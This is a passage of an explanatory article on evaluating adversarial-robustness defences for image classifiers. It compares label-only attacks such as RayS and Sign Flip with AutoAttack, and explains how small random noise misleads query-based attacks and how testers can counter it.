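| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

*Robust accuracy. PGD and the C&W attack are white-box attacks with 100 steps, and SignHunter and Square use scores.*

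Under PGD, all three defences looked better than standard adversarial training and TRADES. Under RayS, all three were worse than both. RayS lowered the robust accuracy by 18 to 28 percentage points compared with PGD, and by 10 to 22 compared with C&W. (Chen and Gu's text gives slightly larger drops from PGD because it uses the results after 20 steps.)

The smallest gap in the table between RayS and a white-box attack is 10.3 percentage points, for C&W on Feature Scattering. Both attacks used the same 1,000 images, and RayS succeeded on at least 103 where C&W failed, so sampling error affects only how well this gap predicts the gap on other images. A robust accuracy near 45% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even if the attacks had used separate samples, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.2 points, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

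Even HopSkipJump, which generally did much worse than RayS, reduced the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation to 70.5%, below PGD's 75.3%.

### Why the other attacks missed these examples

Chen and Gu attribute overstated robustness to the losses that white-box and score-based attacks optimise. While an image is still classified correctly, these attacks use the loss to estimate how close it is to being misclassified, and the loss can be misleading.

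Suppose two altured images of a cat both give "cat" a probability of 0.40. The first gives "dog" 0.39, while the second spreads the remaining 0.60 evenly over nine other classes. Their cross-entropy loss is the same, 0.92, but the first image is much closer to a wrong label. The C&W loss differs between them because it uses the margin. However, it can also mislead an attack, because a small margin may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. RayS compares only points on the boundary, where the one closer to the original image is better by definition.

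The table supports this explanation. PGD and SignHunter both use cross-entropy, and their results differ by no more than about three points on every defence. C&W and Square both use the margin, and their results are within half a point of each other. SignHunter and Square don't compute gradients through the network, so masked gradients alone cannot explain why they also missed so many examples.

### Average decision boundary distance

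Chen and Gu's average decision boundary distance is the average distance to the boundary over all test images, including those whose boundary lies beyond ε. The usual average distortion covers only successful attacks, so it can never exceed ε, and for PGD it is nearly always close to ε.

This measure shows how much a result depends on the choice of ε. Suppose four images have boundary distances of 0.010, 0.030, 0.050 and 0.070 on one model, and 0.010, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.033 on another. At ε = 0.031, both models have a robust accuracy of 50%. However, their average distances are 0.040 and 0.026. At ε = 0.035, the second model's robust accuracy falls to zero.

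Under RayS, the average distance was 0.040 for TRADES, 0.038 for standard adversarial training, and between 0.029 and 0.031 for the three newer defences. Robust accuracy varied by 4.4 percentage points among those three, but their average distances differed by only about half a brightness step, so they are about equally robust by the second measure. Because a mean can hide a group of very vulnerable images, average distance should accompany robust accuracy rather than replace it.

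### What Sign Flip found

Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran Sign Flip and HopSkipJump on four defended models, with up to 100,000 queries per image. Three classify CIFAR-10 images, and one of these combines adversarial training with k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The fourth is an ImageNet model with feature denoising, which smooths its internal features.

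| Defence | PGD | HopSkipJump | Sign Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 34.0% | 25.2% | 29.8% |
| Feature Scattering | 23.2% | 42.0% | 52.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 33.6% | 35.4% | 74.7% |
| Feature denoising (ImageNet) | 88.0% | 44.0% | 51.3% |

*Attack success rates, so higher figures mean a stronger attack.*

The Feature Scattering results agree closely with Chen and Gu's, so two different label-only attacks found the same weakness. If the model has 91.3% accuracy, a success rate of 52.3% gives a robust accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 44.5% under RayS. PGD's success rate of 23.2% gives 70.1%, compared with Chen and Gu's 70.4%.

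On k-winners-take-all, Sign Flip succeeded more than twice as often as PGD. Small changes to the input can change which activations are largest, so the output jumps and its local slope poorly predicts the effect of larger changes.

Feature denoising gave the opposite result. Sign Flip's success rate was 36.7 percentage points below PGD's, although the paper's text describes the gap as about 31%. A tester who ran only Sign Flip would conclude that nearly half the images were robust, when at most 12% were. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the high dimension of ImageNet images.

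They also tested thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a series of bits showing which thresholds it exceeds. The bits change in steps, so ordinary gradients are useless. Sign Flip exposed the weakness without any knowledge of the defence, succeeding on 92.3% of the images within 50,000 queries. BPDA, a white-box attack that replaces the steps with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, succeeded on all of them.

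The other label-only attacks would have missed most of this weakness. HopSkipJump succeeded on 13.1% of the images and Sign-OPT on 8.0%, possibly because both rely on very small test moves, which may not push any pixel value across a threshold.

### AutoAttack and the same defences

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest adversarial change, and the fourth is Square with 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as defeated if any of the four succeeds.

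The next table compares RayS with AutoAttack on the five defences that Chen and Gu tested.

| Defence | Developers' figure | RayS | Square in AutoAttack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.4% | 57.3% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.0% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7% | 46.9% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
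| Sensible Adversarial Training | 57.2% | 42.5% | 61.3% | 34.2% |

*Robust accuracy. AutoAttack used all 10,000 test images and nearly the same perturbation limit as RayS.*

AutoAttack confirmed that the three newer defences were weaker than TRADES and standard adversarial training. RayS and AutoAttack ranked the five models in the same order, except for two that were only 0.2 points apart under AutoAttack. But RayS overstated the robustness of the three newer defences by 8 to 10 points.

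AutoAttack's best results on these three came from attacks that use gradients, so the gradients were still informative. The attack's goal made the difference. The version of PGD with the scale-independent loss left 48% to 49% robust accuracy when it looked for any wrong label, but only 36% to 38% when it tried nine specific target classes in turn. This supports Chen and Gu's view that the attacks had been optimising the wrong quantity.

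The k-winners-take-all model's developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack reduced this to 32.3%. Square, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%, and AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. If Sign Flip attacked the same model, its success rate corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 20.1%, almost the same as Square's result.

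AutoAttack revealed similar problems in many other defences. For all but one of 49 models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

### Is a label-only check still useful?

AutoAttack has made label-only checks less necessary because it uses better losses and includes an attack that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

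RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, also records results from attacks stronger than AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models at the time and listed both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack.

RayS might still add something as a second gradient-free attack. It found many more adversarial examples than Square did on the three defences with overstated robustness, and it would also help with defences such as AAA that alter only the scores. Neither Chen and Gu nor Croce and Hein report how many images RayS succeeds on where AutoAttack fails, which would be a useful measure of what it adds.

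Djilani and colleagues tested newer ImageNet models that AutoAttack had already evaluated. They used 5,000 images and a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016.

| Model | Sign Flip | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 4.3% | 16.1% | 43.8% |
| WideResNet-50, standard adversarial training | 3.8% | 15.1% | 42.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, newer training methods | 1.4% | 8.6% | 26.0% |
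| Swin-L, newer training methods | 1.7% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

*Attack success rates.*

The newer methods, which combine adversarial training with pre-training on more data, heavier alteration of the training images, and averaging of the model's weights, reduced the success rates of all three attacks. Attacks that transfer examples from ordinary surrogate models did even worse than Square, succeeding about 1% of the time or less on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues conclude that a model's result under AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to its resistance to black-box attacks.

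These results probably understate what label-only attackers can do, because Sign Flip and Square had only 1,000 queries per image. Sign Flip had typically needed more than that on an undefended ResNet-50, even with a looser limit. Here it succeeded on less than 40% of the images even against the undefended model. Djilani and colleagues found that doubling the queries did not change the overall pattern, but 2,000 is still far below the 100,000 used in the earlier Sign Flip tests. The table is evidence that these models resist attacks with few queries, and AutoAttack's results are a much better measure of their worst-case robustness.

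### How random noise misleads a label-only attack

Some defences add a little random noise to each image before classifying it. Ordinary images are usually far enough from the decision boundary to keep their labels. But a label-only attack makes most of its queries near the boundary, where a little noise can change the label.

Binary search is especially vulnerable to noise because it never rechecks a label. Suppose the boundary is at 0.40 and the attacker searches between 0 and 0.60. The model correctly returns "cat" at 0.30 and "dog" at 0.45. At 0.375 the correct label is "cat", but noise changes it to "dog". The search then discards everything beyond 0.375, so it can never find the boundary.

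The attacker now has an image that the model usually classifies correctly and a distance that is too short. RayS accepts a new direction only if it gives a shorter distance than this one, so its fast check rejects directions that would have been real improvements, and the attack can get stuck.

Noise disrupts Sign-OPT's test even more. Suppose the current distance is 3 on a 224 × 224 image, and the attacker tilts the direction by 0.005. The test point moves by 0.015, but almost entirely parallel to the boundary, so its distance to the boundary typically changes by only about 0.00004. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per input value, a quarter of a brightness step, typically changes that distance by 0.001. This is 26 times as much, so the test returns the right sign only about 51.5% of the time.

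Byun, Go and Kim measured the effect on several attacks in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021). The table gives their results for an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 20,000 queries and an L2 limit of 5.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 88.0% | 99.6% |
| Noise of 0.001 | 76.1% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 75.5% | 7.2% | 8.4% |
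| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% |

*The last two columns give attack success rates.*

Noise of 0.01 leaves the adversarial examples in place but makes them harder to find with queries. The model with this noise therefore looks far more robust than the adversarially trained one when judged by these attacks alone. Byun and colleagues write that such small noise cannot prevent white-box attacks.

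They also measured how often noise changed the label. On clean CIFAR-10 images, noise of 0.001 changed it 0.2% of the time and noise of 0.01 changed it 2.1% of the time. For the queries made by label-only attacks, the rates were 22% and 25%.

A distance that grows as the attack continues is one warning sign. With noise of 0.01, the average L2 distance under Sign-OPT rose from 41 after 5,000 queries to 88 after 20,000. Without noise, it fell from 9.7 to 2.4.

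### Testing a noisy model properly

An attacker can repeat each query and take the most common label. In the Sign-OPT example, the attacker would need about 3,000 repeats to get the right sign 95% of the time. With a tilt ten times as large, each label gives the right sign about 65% of the time, so about 30 repeats are enough. But a larger tilt measures the local slope less accurately, so the attacker has to balance that error against the noise in the labels.

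Byun and colleagues tried repeating queries with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.01. They conclude that the number of queries needed limits this approach. At 10,000 queries, five repeats reduced the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. But at 200,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of the images with 20 repeats and 31.0% without repeats. Many repeats may be impractical for an outside attacker, but a researcher testing a defence can run them.

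Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that earlier work overrated small noise as a defense because it did not let attackers use larger test moves. On CIFAR-10, a score-based attack called NES almost never failed when its test moves were as large as the noise. Averaging ten repeats of each query also helped the Square attack within the same budget of 10,000 queries, reducing its failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet.

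Qin and colleagues also prove a limit on how often noise reverses a comparison between two images. If ν is the standard deviation of the noise, h is the true difference in loss and L₀ limits how fast the loss can change, the probability of a reversal is at most

2L₀ν√d/|h|.

Larger noise raises this limit and a larger difference lowers it. But an upper limit cannot prove that noise often misleads the attacker. For a 224 × 224 image with ν = 0.02, the limit is uninformative unless the two images are more than 15.5 apart in L2 norm, because otherwise it is above 1. The experiments are better evidence that the ratio of the noise to the attacker's test move matters.

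A researcher who has the model can avoid most of these difficulties. Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step of PGD, and Square accepts a change only if it improves the average loss over 20 runs. On all nine randomised models, this gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, in the most extreme case 9.9% instead of 47.6%. For models where the randomness had little effect, Croce and Hein turned off the averaging, attacked one model as if it were deterministic, and reused the resulting images on the others.

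The final adversarial images also need repeated testing. Croce and Hein left FAB out of these experiments because it returns images so close to the boundary that a slight variation in the model can restore the correct label. OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS also return images close to the boundary, so a researcher using them to test a noisy model should move each image slightly further past the boundary while keeping it within ε, query it many times, and report how often the model misclassifies it.
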